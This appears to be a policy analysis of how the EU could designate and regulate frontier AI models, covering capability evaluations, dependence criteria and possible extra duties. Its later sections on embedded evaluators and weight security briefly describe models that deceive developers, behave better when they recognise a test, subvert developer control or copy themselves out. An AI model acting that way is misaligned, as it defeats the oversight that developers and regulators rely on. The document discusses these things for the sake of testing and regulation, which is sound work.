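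A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the statistical method used. In March 2026, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would take a model from 11 hours to 8.8. If a law had set its threshold at ten hours, the correction alone would have moved that model out of the stricter class.

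For now, time horizons could support an absolute test with a fairly low threshold, but not a relative test. For instance, METR's result is good evidence that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of more than eight hours, but it can't show that the model was ahead of a rival that had also reached the end of the scale. To compare such models, METR or someone else would need many more tasks that take people several days, and paying skilled people to complete them is expensive.

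### Domain evaluations

The most direct way to test whether a model can break into networks is to have it try. To finish a cyber range (a simulated network), a model must find weaknesses, exploit them and combine the results over many steps. A benchmark of separate questions can't show whether a model can sustain this. The JRC treated the subject separately from general capability and commissioned *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) to study how far safety benchmarks can help.

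A regulator using a range must still decide in advance how many attempts a model gets and how many it must complete. One argument for requiring only a single complete run is that a criminal who can run an attack a thousand times may need only one success. But a relative test with that threshold would depend heavily on luck. If two equally good models each finish one run in ten on average, there is a fair chance that only one of them will finish a run in its first five attempts. Real networks also have defenders who may notice an intruder, so success in a simulation is stronger evidence of a model's skill than of the damage it would do.

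Biological capabilities are harder to test because nobody should build a weapon to find out whether a model helps. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Anthropic's November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams of people worked with the model. In a group working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second, higher threshold for biological risk.

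These results help a regulator judge how dangerous Mythos 5.2 is, but not whether it is uniquely capable, because Anthropic compared it only with an earlier Anthropic model. A rival model might have saved the same teams just as much time. To show that no other model could, a regulator would have to repeat the exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's best model, using new participants each time. That might take months, and by then newer versions of the models would probably be out.

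Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on biology but objects to how it makes such decisions. He thinks the company collects a lot of data and then relies on "vibes", without having said what result would have crossed the threshold. A company can choose to work that way, but if a regulator imposed duties on this basis, the provider could ask which number it had exceeded. A regulator using an absolute test therefore needs to set the danger level in writing before the evaluation begins.

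A lead in one domain doesn't necessarily last any longer than an overall lead. On 9 November, Mythos 5.2 set a new record on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research work, scoring 74.6% against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, as Hindustan Times reported. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. According to Newsroom America, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra on this test by nine percentage points. If both companies measured GPT-6 Astra in the same way, that would put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 77% and end Mythos 5.2's record after eight days.

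### How test set-up changes the score

Evaluation results depend partly on the harness, the software that passes the model each task, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments in which a player has to work out what to do. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

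The same model may look mediocre or nearly perfect depending on the software around it. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session older material is dropped or summarized, and a summary may omit why something failed an hour earlier. OpenAI describes a feature in its coding tool Codex that instead lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session. Such a feature can help a model avoid repeating its mistakes.

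For an absolute test, a regulator should use the higher of the two ARC scores, because an attacker will use the best tools available and a danger threshold means little if testers hold the model back. For a relative test, the regulator needs the same conditions for every model, which favours the standard harness. But a common harness can suit one company's model better than another's, so the regulator would be wise to run a second comparison in which each provider may use its own software. If a model leads in both, its provider will find it hard to attribute that lead to the set-up.

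Safeguards cause a similar problem. Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests, and depending on the settings, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer them instead. This happened on roughly 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer gets. The same issue arose in November, when OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's published result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

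According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Testing only Fable would therefore measure the safeguards along with the model. The Commission's position is that safety measures generally do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class, which suggests that it should test Mythos, the less restricted version. Independent evaluators could not do this with the earlier Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. The Commission could demand access under Article 92, which gives it an advantage over anyone who compiles a public index.

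The same power matters for unreleased models. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that this figure refers to an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2, although he thinks the two are fairly close. If Anthropic has an unreleased model better than its public one, other laboratories may well have one too, and a model that looks unique among released products might have an unreleased equal at a rival. This would not prevent a designation, because the working definition counts only available models, but the Commission would want to know how soon the model is likely to stop being unique.

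Outsiders can rarely check such evidence. According to Globaia's summary, the METR assessment is a subjective estimate about one laboratory, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. A regulator would face the same conflict between protecting trade secrets and giving its reasons, and would also have to protect rivals' secrets.

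### Early notice from the Code of Practice

A regulator that starts preparing tests when a model comes out will usually be too late, but the Code of Practice offers a way to start sooner. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter must define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain their assumptions. All of this goes in the safety framework that each signatory gives the AI Office.

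Suppose a company's best model can help an expert find flaws in software, and the next tier is for models that can attack a protected network without human help. The company estimates a 60% chance of reaching that tier by June 2027. The AI Office could use the months before then to build a suitable test network, hire testers and agree on how many successful runs would show that a model had reached the tier.

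Each company forecasts only its own progress, but the AI Office receives every signatory's framework and can compare them. If one company expects to reach a tier in the spring and the others a year later, a period of unique capability is likely. The Office would know roughly when to expect that period and how long it might last, which no outside index can show.

The comparison would be rough, because companies write their own tiers. OpenAI's "Critical" tier may not match another laboratory's top tier, so the Office would first have to translate the tiers into a common scale. Companies that have not signed the chapter, such as Meta and DeepSeek, do not have to give the Office a forecast. A signatory might also forecast a late date if it suspected that an early one would attract attention, although the Office would soon ask for an explanation if the company kept reaching tiers earlier than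 forecast.

The forecasts also go out of date quickly. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner in some circumstances. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. It came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office could ask the few companies at the frontier for a new estimate every quarter, and for an immediate one whenever a training run goes better than expected. The Code does not require quarterly forecasts, so for now the Office would have to rely on the companies' cooperation.

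## What would make a model strategically significant?

A lead in capability now tends to last for weeks, whereas dependence on a model builds up slowly and is hard to undo. A hospital that has spent a year fitting a model into its records system won't drop it just because a better one comes out. A regulator would therefore have more time to examine a strategically significant model than a uniquely capable one, but it would first have to decide what to measure. It could start with the UK's digital markets law, the EU's rules on technology suppliers to banks, and Annex XIII of the AI Act.

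### The UK's "position of strategic significance"

Under the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity, such as running a search engine, and then set rules for its conduct there. The company must have a "position of strategic significance". Section 6 of the UK Act, in force since January 2025, requires at least one of four things:

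- the company has significant size or scale in the activity;
- a significant number of other businesses use the activity in their own work;
- the company's position would let it extend its market power to a range of other activities;
- its position lets it determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave.

These conditions are broad and contain no numbers. The developer of almost any popular model could meet the second. The UK law's stricter requirements are that the company must also have substantial and entrenched market power, which the CMA assesses over at least the next five years, and a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A small company whose model ran every ambulance service in the country could therefore have a position of strategic significance without being designated.

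The CMA has designated Google in general search and search advertising, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. It has not designated any company for an AI model itself, but a designation can cover AI features within a larger product. The CMA's June 2025 proposal on Google search included AI-based search features but not the Gemini assistant, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CMA proposes to designate Google with strategic market status* (2025). The CMA noted that far fewer people used AI assistants than Google search.

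The CMA's latest case is closer to the kind of dependence that matters here. In October 2026 it proposed to designate Microsoft for its business software, which more than a million UK organisations use. The proposal covers Windows, Office and the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistants. Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) reports that the CMA based strategic significance on Microsoft's reach across organisations of every size and sector and its central role in their IT. Microsoft disagrees and says customers can use its products alongside competing services, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to decide. If it misses such a deadline, the law treats the company as not designated.

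The UK status attaches to a company's activity, so it still applies when the company releases a new version of its product. The AI Act designates models, which developers replace several times a year. If a provider moved all its hospital customers to a successor from a new training run, the hospitals would be just as dependent as before, but the old model's designation might not carry over.

### Critical suppliers under DORA

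The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails. It lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. They apply four criteria:

- how badly financial services across the Union would suffer if the supplier failed;
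- how important the financial firms that rely on the supplier are;
- whether those firms rely on it for critical or important functions;
- how hard it would be to replace.

A 2024 Commission delegated regulation sets out how to measure the criteria. For the first, the authorities look at the share of financial firms of each type that use the supplier for critical or important functions, and at the share of total assets those firms hold. A supplier to many small savings banks might have a large share of the firms but a tiny share of the assets. For the second, the authorities count the systemically important banks among the supplier's customers. According to Springlex's *Article 1 Assessment approach* (2024), a supplier normally has to pass initial tests of its impact, its customers' importance and its replaceability before the authorities assess it in full. A very popular supplier may therefore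 drop out early if its customers could easily switch to another.

The European Supervisory Authorities know which technology suppliers financial firms depend on because the firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. The authorities collected these registers, assessed the suppliers with national supervisors, and let those they considered critical respond before making final decisions, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

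The list contains no company that only does AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. According to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, said in December 2026 that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future and were interested in joining, but he gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected a designation "sooner rather than later".

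Incidents at financial firms also give some evidence of how much harm dependence does. The firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% came from failures at outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. But two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. Supplier failures are evidently common and usually minor, so a test of strategic significance should consider how severe a failure would be as well as how many customers it would affect.

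### Ten thousand business users

Annex XIII of the AI Act uses a much simpler test, presuming that a model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This presumption settles only one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model.

A threshold of 10,000 business users is low for a test of market impact. Microsoft's business software has a hundred times that many customer organisations in the UK alone. The threshold also doesn't depend on what users do with the model. A model that 10,000 florists use to write newsletters is presumed to have a high impact, while one that 400 electricity grid operators use to balance supply is not.

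The wording could count too many users or too few. "Made available to" seems to include customers who never open the model, so a model bundled with a popular office program could pass the threshold on its first day. "Registered" seems to exclude a hospital that uses the model through another company's software, because only the software company has an account with the model's provider. The Act also doesn't define "business user", and a public hospital might not count as a business.

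### Counting the people who use a model

The most detailed proposal for measuring use is in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy et al., 2025), one of the six studies that the Joint Research Centre commissioned. The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for instance by typing questions or uploading documents. It excludes indirect contact, such as having a loan application rejected by a bank's AI system, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count towards the reach of every major model.

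Under the proposal, every company that offers access to a model above a minimum number of users, including companies that host someone else's model, would report each month how many people had sent it more than a few requests. The regulator would add up the figures for each model. If a developer has one customer that runs a chatbot with two million users, the developer would report a single user, but the chatbot company would report the two million. Röttger and colleagues accept that this counts some people twice but expect the effect to be negligible. They reject surveys because people rarely know which version of a model they are using. They also reject public figures such as downloads or search volume, which measure popularity more than use.

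They expect the minimum for reporting to be in the thousands of users, so that hundreds of companies would report. Reach might start to count towards systemic risk only once a model has millions of users. This may not be far from the Annex XIII figure of 10,000 businesses, which would have a million users in total if each had a hundred.

Röttger and colleagues worry about a different danger, that a widely used model with a political or cultural bias could gradually shift what a whole society believes. They think such harm is almost certainly happening already, but that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. They do not cover the use of models in infrastructure, health care and finance, which is most of what would make a model strategically significant. They also leave open whether the Act allows anyone to demand the monthly reports.

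### Five criteria

No law combines all of these ideas, but a regulator could build a test for models from them:

| Criterion | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Dependent users | Share of each sector that uses the model, directly or inside other software, and the patients or deposits those organisations are responsible for |
| Critical services | Essential functions that stop or slow down badly without the model |
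| Ease of replacement | Days needed to switch to another model and return to normal service |
| Concentration of supply | Independent providers with a suitable model and enough spare capacity |
| Harm if access ends | Amount of service lost before a replacement works |

The first two come largely from DORA, whose criteria include who uses a supplier and what they use it for. A bank that uses a model to answer questions about opening hours could lose it for a week without much harm. If the same model checks payments for fraud, the bank may have to start delaying transfers within an hour of losing it.

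A model can be harder to replace than it seems. Connecting a hospital's software to a different model may take an afternoon, but checking that the new model doesn't misread drug doses could take weeks. A regulator should therefore ask for the results of a trial in which the hospital actually switches models, and give little weight to a provider's assurance that rivals exist.

A model can also have fewer alternatives than it appears to. If four of its five rivals run in the same company's data centres, a disruption at that company could make all four unavailable at once. And none of the five might have enough spare chips to take on half of Europe's hospitals at short notice.

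The last criterion brings the others together in a rough estimate:

service lost = organisations affected × share of work lost × days until a replacement works

### Locksmith and Clerk

Two hypothetical models illustrate the criteria. Locksmith is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and a few hundred security firms use it. Clerk writes and sorts documents about as well as five other models, but sixty software companies have built it into programs for hospitals and banks.

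| | Locksmith | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Registered business users in the Union | 400 | 60 |
| Organisations that use it through other firms' software | 0 | 1,200 hospitals and 900 banks |
| People who use it directly each month | 5,000 | 350,000 |
| Rival models good enough to replace it | 0 | 5 |
| Effect of losing it | Security firms return to older, slower tools | Hospitals lose 15% of their work |
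| Days until a replacement works | Unknown | 30 |

If Clerk's provider went bankrupt and switched it off, the loss to hospitals alone would be:

1,200 × 0.15 × 30 = 5,400 hospital-days

That is equivalent to closing 180 hospitals for a month. If every hospital had rehearsed the switch and could complete it in three days, the loss would fall to 540 hospital-days. Clerk would then be far less significant, even though its capabilities would be unchanged.

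A model's uniqueness is a poor guide to how much its customers depend on it. No other model matches Locksmith, but its customers could manage without it. Clerk's customers could not quickly switch to any of its five adequate rivals. Locksmith could still do great damage in the wrong hands, but that risk comes from its capabilities, and the Act's capability criteria already cover it.

The existing tests would mostly miss Clerk. It has only 60 registered business users, fewer than Locksmith, so the Annex XIII presumption does not apply. Its 350,000 direct users are below the millions that Röttger and colleagues have in mind, and they would not count the patients. In the UK, the CMA would struggle to show substantial market power in a company with five good rivals, and the company's turnover might be too low. DORA's authorities would consider the 900 banks but not the hospitals.

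The Commission might not know that Clerk was a candidate. Clerk's provider knows its sixty customers but not necessarily the 2,100 institutions behind them. The AI Act makes providers pass information down to the companies that build on their models, but it does not require those companies to report back who uses the result. The Commission can ask the provider for this information, but the provider may not have it. DORA solves this by having the customers keep the records. A register for every sector would create a lot of paperwork, so it would make sense to start with hospitals, energy and a few other essential services.

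### Does dependence count as systemic risk?

If the Commission did find Clerk, the low user count would not stop the Commission from designating it, because a model does not have to meet every criterion in Annex XIII. The obstacle is that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Clerk easily meets the rest of the definition. Losing thousands of hospital-days would harm public health, and a single fault could spread through sixty software companies to 2,100 institutions. But on the reading that Hacker and colleagues think fits the Act best, a risk is specific only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. They understand risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. If there is a 2% chance each year that Clerk disappears without warning, the expected loss is:

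0.02 × 5,400 = 108 hospital-days a year

If the hospitals replaced Clerk with the best model in the world, from an equally reliable provider, the expected loss would still be 108 hospital-days, because the loss depends on how they use the model and how quickly they can switch. Dependence alone therefore does not fit the definition.

Röttger and colleagues are more optimistic about using reach, which they consider legally feasible. They cite the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach", and similar wording in Recital 111. The Commission could also point to the word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b). This is a respectable argument, but recitals cannot override a definition in the Act itself. According to the study, any reasonably capable model can also have the biases at issue, which makes it hard to call them specific to frontier models. If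 Clerk's provider went to court, it would probably win.

Reach works better as a supporting reason. If Locksmith's abilities were built into the software of 2,100 banks and hospitals, a way to bypass its safeguards could do far more damage than if 400 security firms used the model. The risk would still come from a high-impact capability, and the number and kind of users would show how far that risk could spread.

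Hacker and colleagues would prefer to change the law so that it defines systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and sets separate conditions for which models have the Article 55 duties. They argue that less advanced models can cause systemic risk too, and they describe the widespread adoption of one model as a "monoculture" that can fail everywhere at once. They also point out that a model can fall out of the systemic-risk class because better ones have appeared, even though its risks and the places that use it are unchanged.

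Legislators could also leave the AI Act alone and deal with dependence sector by sector, as DORA does for finance. A similar law for health care would cover Clerk without anyone having to argue that an ordinary model is at the frontier, and health authorities know more about hospitals than the AI Office does. But this approach would require a new law for each sector, and no single authority would necessarily notice that banks, hospitals and power companies all depended on the same model.

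### National security and industrial policy

"Strategic" can also mean important for defence, or for Europe's competitive position against the United States and China. The Act gives the Commission little basis for designating a model on those grounds, though a politician might well want it to.

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act accordingly preserves national powers over security and excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the Commission designated a model because several armies relied on it, the decision would be based on a matter that the Treaty leaves to national governments. The Commission can still designate a model that both hospitals and armies use, but it should justify the designation by the hospitals' reliance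 on the model.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes public security but not national security, so the Commission can act on the danger that criminals will use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The line between the two is not always clear, but in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, 2020) the Court of Justice associated national security with threats to the basic structures of a state and distinguished it from public security in general. It also held that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by invoking national security, so calling a domestic model a security asset would probably not protect it from designation.

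Industrial policy is an even weaker ground. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers laws to improve the internal market. Article 173 of the same treaty lets the Union support industrial competitiveness but rules out harmonising national laws for that purpose. The criteria in Annex XIII do not mention a provider's nationality. If the Commission designated an American model to relieve competitive pressure on Mistral, or declined to designate a Mistral model for the same reason, it would be using its power for a purpose the Act does not authorise, which is a ground for annulment in EU law.

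Foreign ownership may still be relevant as evidence. If a government outside the Union could order a provider to cut off European customers, sudden withdrawal is more likely, and Clerk's 2% chance of it might become 5%. That would make the dependence more dangerous, but still unrelated to high-impact capabilities.

The Union can still regulate dependence under Article 114. DORA, which has the same legal basis, designates suppliers whose failure could interrupt financial services across the Union. Parliament and Council could add a similar test for models to the AI Act if they justified it by the need to keep essential services running throughout the internal market.

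## What extra obligations could follow from a designation?

When the Commission designates a model today, the provider takes on only the four duties in Article 55. A general duty beyond those four would need new legislation, but legislators could draw on existing examples. The Code of Practice already contains milder versions of several possible duties, AI companies have promised to take on others, and US states are writing their own rules.

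An extra duty makes sense only if it addresses the reason for the designation. A model's capability is a reason to test, secure or restrict it, while users' dependence on a model is a reason to keep it running and to warn them before anything changes. Clerk is the ordinary model inside the software of 2,100 hospitals and banks, and guarding it against foreign spies would achieve little because they could use five similar models. Locksmith is the hypothetical model that breaks into software better than any rival. Forcing its provider to keep it available for a year could be dangerous, since switching it off may be the safest response if someone gets past its safeguards.

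| Possible duty | In the Code now | What would be new | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Outside testers, with two exceptions | Binding on all providers, with fewer exceptions | Capability |
| Evaluators inside the company | Nothing | Outsiders at work during training | Capability |
| Approved safety case | A written justification | Approval by someone other than the provider | Capability |
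| Stronger protection of weights | Protection against criminals and insiders | Protection against foreign states | Capability |
| Staged access | An optional safeguard | A compulsory order of release | Capability |
| Access for authorities and defenders | Free access for some evaluators after release | Access before release | Capability |
| Faster incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 24 hours, plus near misses | Both |
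| Continuity and notice | Nothing | Advance warning and a handover period | Dependence |

### Independent evaluation before release

Article 55 requires providers to test their models but does not specify who must do the testing. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to use both their own staff and qualified outside evaluators. Signatories must give the outside evaluators enough computing power, information and time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. When a test requires it, the evaluators also get access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

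A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A binding duty would cover companies that refused to sign the Code of Practice, such as Meta. It could also remove the exception for providers that search for an evaluator and cannot find one, although a provider might then have to hold back a model through no fault of its own. To avoid that, the AI Office could appoint an evaluator or test the model itself.

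Legislators could also stop companies from choosing their own testers. Anthropic has proposed similar rules, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under its proposal, the largest developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient one.

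The delay depends mostly on how many tests run at once. The Code names four risks that every signatory must examine, including cyber offence and loss of control. Four teams working at the same time could finish in four weeks, while one team examining one risk at a time would need sixteen. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so even four weeks is a large part of a release cycle. But signatories have already accepted this wait, so most of the new delay would fall on companies that have not signed the Code.

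### "Similarly safe" models

The exception for similarly safe models affects more than outside testing. In effect, it makes the Code's duties heavier for models that bring something new. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of three models that Anthropic might train together. The talk says that if Anthropic shows that Opus, the strongest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do for the two smaller models.

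A model must meet three conditions to qualify. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. Finally, the provider must not know of any other difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

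The comparison is made separately for each risk. A new model that is much better at hacking but no better at biology needs outside evaluation for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. If the model is similarly safe for every risk, its provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's safety report or update the report every six months.

A provider can use another model's assessment to skip its own only if it has detailed inside knowledge of that reference model, which in practice is usually one of its own. When OpenAI caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, it could not have relied on Anthropic's assessment, because it had no access to Mythos's weights and little other information about the model. Unlike a test of unique capability, the rule therefore covers later dangerous models as well as the first.

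One weakness is that the provider judges the similarity itself. Another is that a model on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Legislators could still borrow this rule for a further tier. The extra duties would then apply only when a provider's model goes materially beyond what that provider has already assessed, and the AI Office would not have to rank the whole market.

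### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testing usually happens just before release, when much of the danger may already have passed unnoticed, since a model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

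On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to "embedded evaluators", outside teams with desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of its own risk staff, who would be free to publish their findings. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objects that much of what Amodei described had been binding in the EU since August 2025. That is fair for adversarial testing, risk mitigation and cybersecurity, but neither Article 55 nor the Code requires companies to embed outside evaluators.

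Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" as well. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens this arrangement to contract work.

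The terms give assessors less access than an employee would have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

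Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how much such terms matter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was down for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A law could make these useful protections the minimum and also let evaluators choose whom they speak to.

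Anthropic has gone further with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. The Code requires independent evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. Accenture is large enough to argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic, but it has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with a business partner.

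The work takes little staff time. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or two years of one person's work. Qualified people are harder to find, and METR is already working with both companies. Evaluators also need enough time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident spent a total of six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

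### A safety case before training or release

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators write them for their plants. For an AI model, the argument might be that the model can't help an amateur make a weapon, or that it could but the safeguards would stop this.

Signatories to the Code already write something similar. Their report to the AI Office must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable. However, the company approves its own argument. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, but if it accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the full version can come up to 15 business days later. By then, the public may have had the model for three weeks.

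The new element would be that somebody else has to agree. OpenAI says its embedded assessments complement its own safety cases, and Apollo's work there offers an idea of what outsiders could check. It will assess four claims:

- training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' control;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- the model has not attempted it during internal use;
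- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify claims like these and publish the result. Under this proposal, a company wouldn't need anyone's permission to release a model, but it would find it awkward to do so after an evaluator had publicly refuted its main safety claim.

Approval before release could be modelled on EU merger control. Companies must wait to complete a large merger while the Commission examines it, but the first stage normally lasts 25 working days, and the merger counts as cleared if the Commission misses its deadline. A similar rule for AI models would prevent an understaffed AI Office from blocking a model through delay alone, but it would also allow a dangerous model to be released if the Office didn't finish its review in time.

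Approval before further training is harder to justify for most models. Nobody can test abilities that a model doesn't have yet, so the company would have to argue from forecasts. Waiting can also be expensive. If a developer keeps 100,000 chips idle for 30 days and each costs €2 an hour, the pause costs:

100,000 × 24 × 30 × €2 = €144 million

A developer with other work for the chips would lose much less. Even so, this duty would be easier to defend if it applied only when a model reached a written danger level during training, such as the ability to attack a protected network without help. The Code already requires lighter evaluations at set points during development, so a regulator could use those points to decide when a company has to stop and wait.

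### Protecting the weights

Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, which the Code makes more specific. Signatories must keep a register of every copy of an unreleased model, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them, run background checks on staff with access, and isolate the model so that it can't copy itself out.

Under the Code, companies must at least plan for insiders and for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more. The Code also mentions "other expected threat actors", so the AI Office could argue that a company with an exceptional model must expect state attackers as well. A stricter duty would make this explicit. It could also require regular outside security reviews, which the Code requires only when a company lacks in-house expertise.

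One of the Code's measures protects against theft by limiting how fast data can leave the servers. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and an intruder can send out one megabyte per second, the theft takes about twelve days. At ten kilobytes per second, it takes more than three years, and somebody will probably notice before it finishes. But such limits also slow down researchers who move large files for legitimate reasons.

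The security commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the leading ones, and defences against states take much longer than that to build. A special duty for one model might therefore end before the provider had finished building them. It would be more practical to apply the duty to the provider's infrastructure and keep it in place from one model to the next.

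### Who gets access first

Under staged access, a provider opens a model to a small group of vetted users and then gradually to everyone else. The Code lists this as one possible safeguard, along with initially withholding the weights, and lets the provider choose. Anthropic chose staged access for Claude Mythos Preview. Kuśmierz (2026), in *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, interprets this restricted release as the kind of risk mitigation the Code recommends, and thinks other developers may soon have to delay public access to their most advanced systems.

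A designation could require providers to give defenders a fixed head start. The provider of a model like Locksmith might have to offer the EU's cybersecurity agency and the makers of widely used software six weeks of access before anyone else could buy it. The Code already mentions offering tools that help others protect themselves, but it doesn't require providers to do so, and a company that chooses its own partners may overlook a small European hospital supplier.

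EU authorities would also need early access. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access when it investigates a model, but the Commission has no standing right to try every exceptional model before release. The Code's guarantee of free access for independent evaluators applies mainly after release. Legislators could require providers to give the AI Office a working account as soon as a model reaches a danger level in the provider's own tests. The burden on the provider would be modest, but the Office would need staff who can test the model.

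Access can't expand very far without undermining the point of staging. If each of 40 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking access to an attacker during the head start, and the chances are independent, the overall probability of a leak is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

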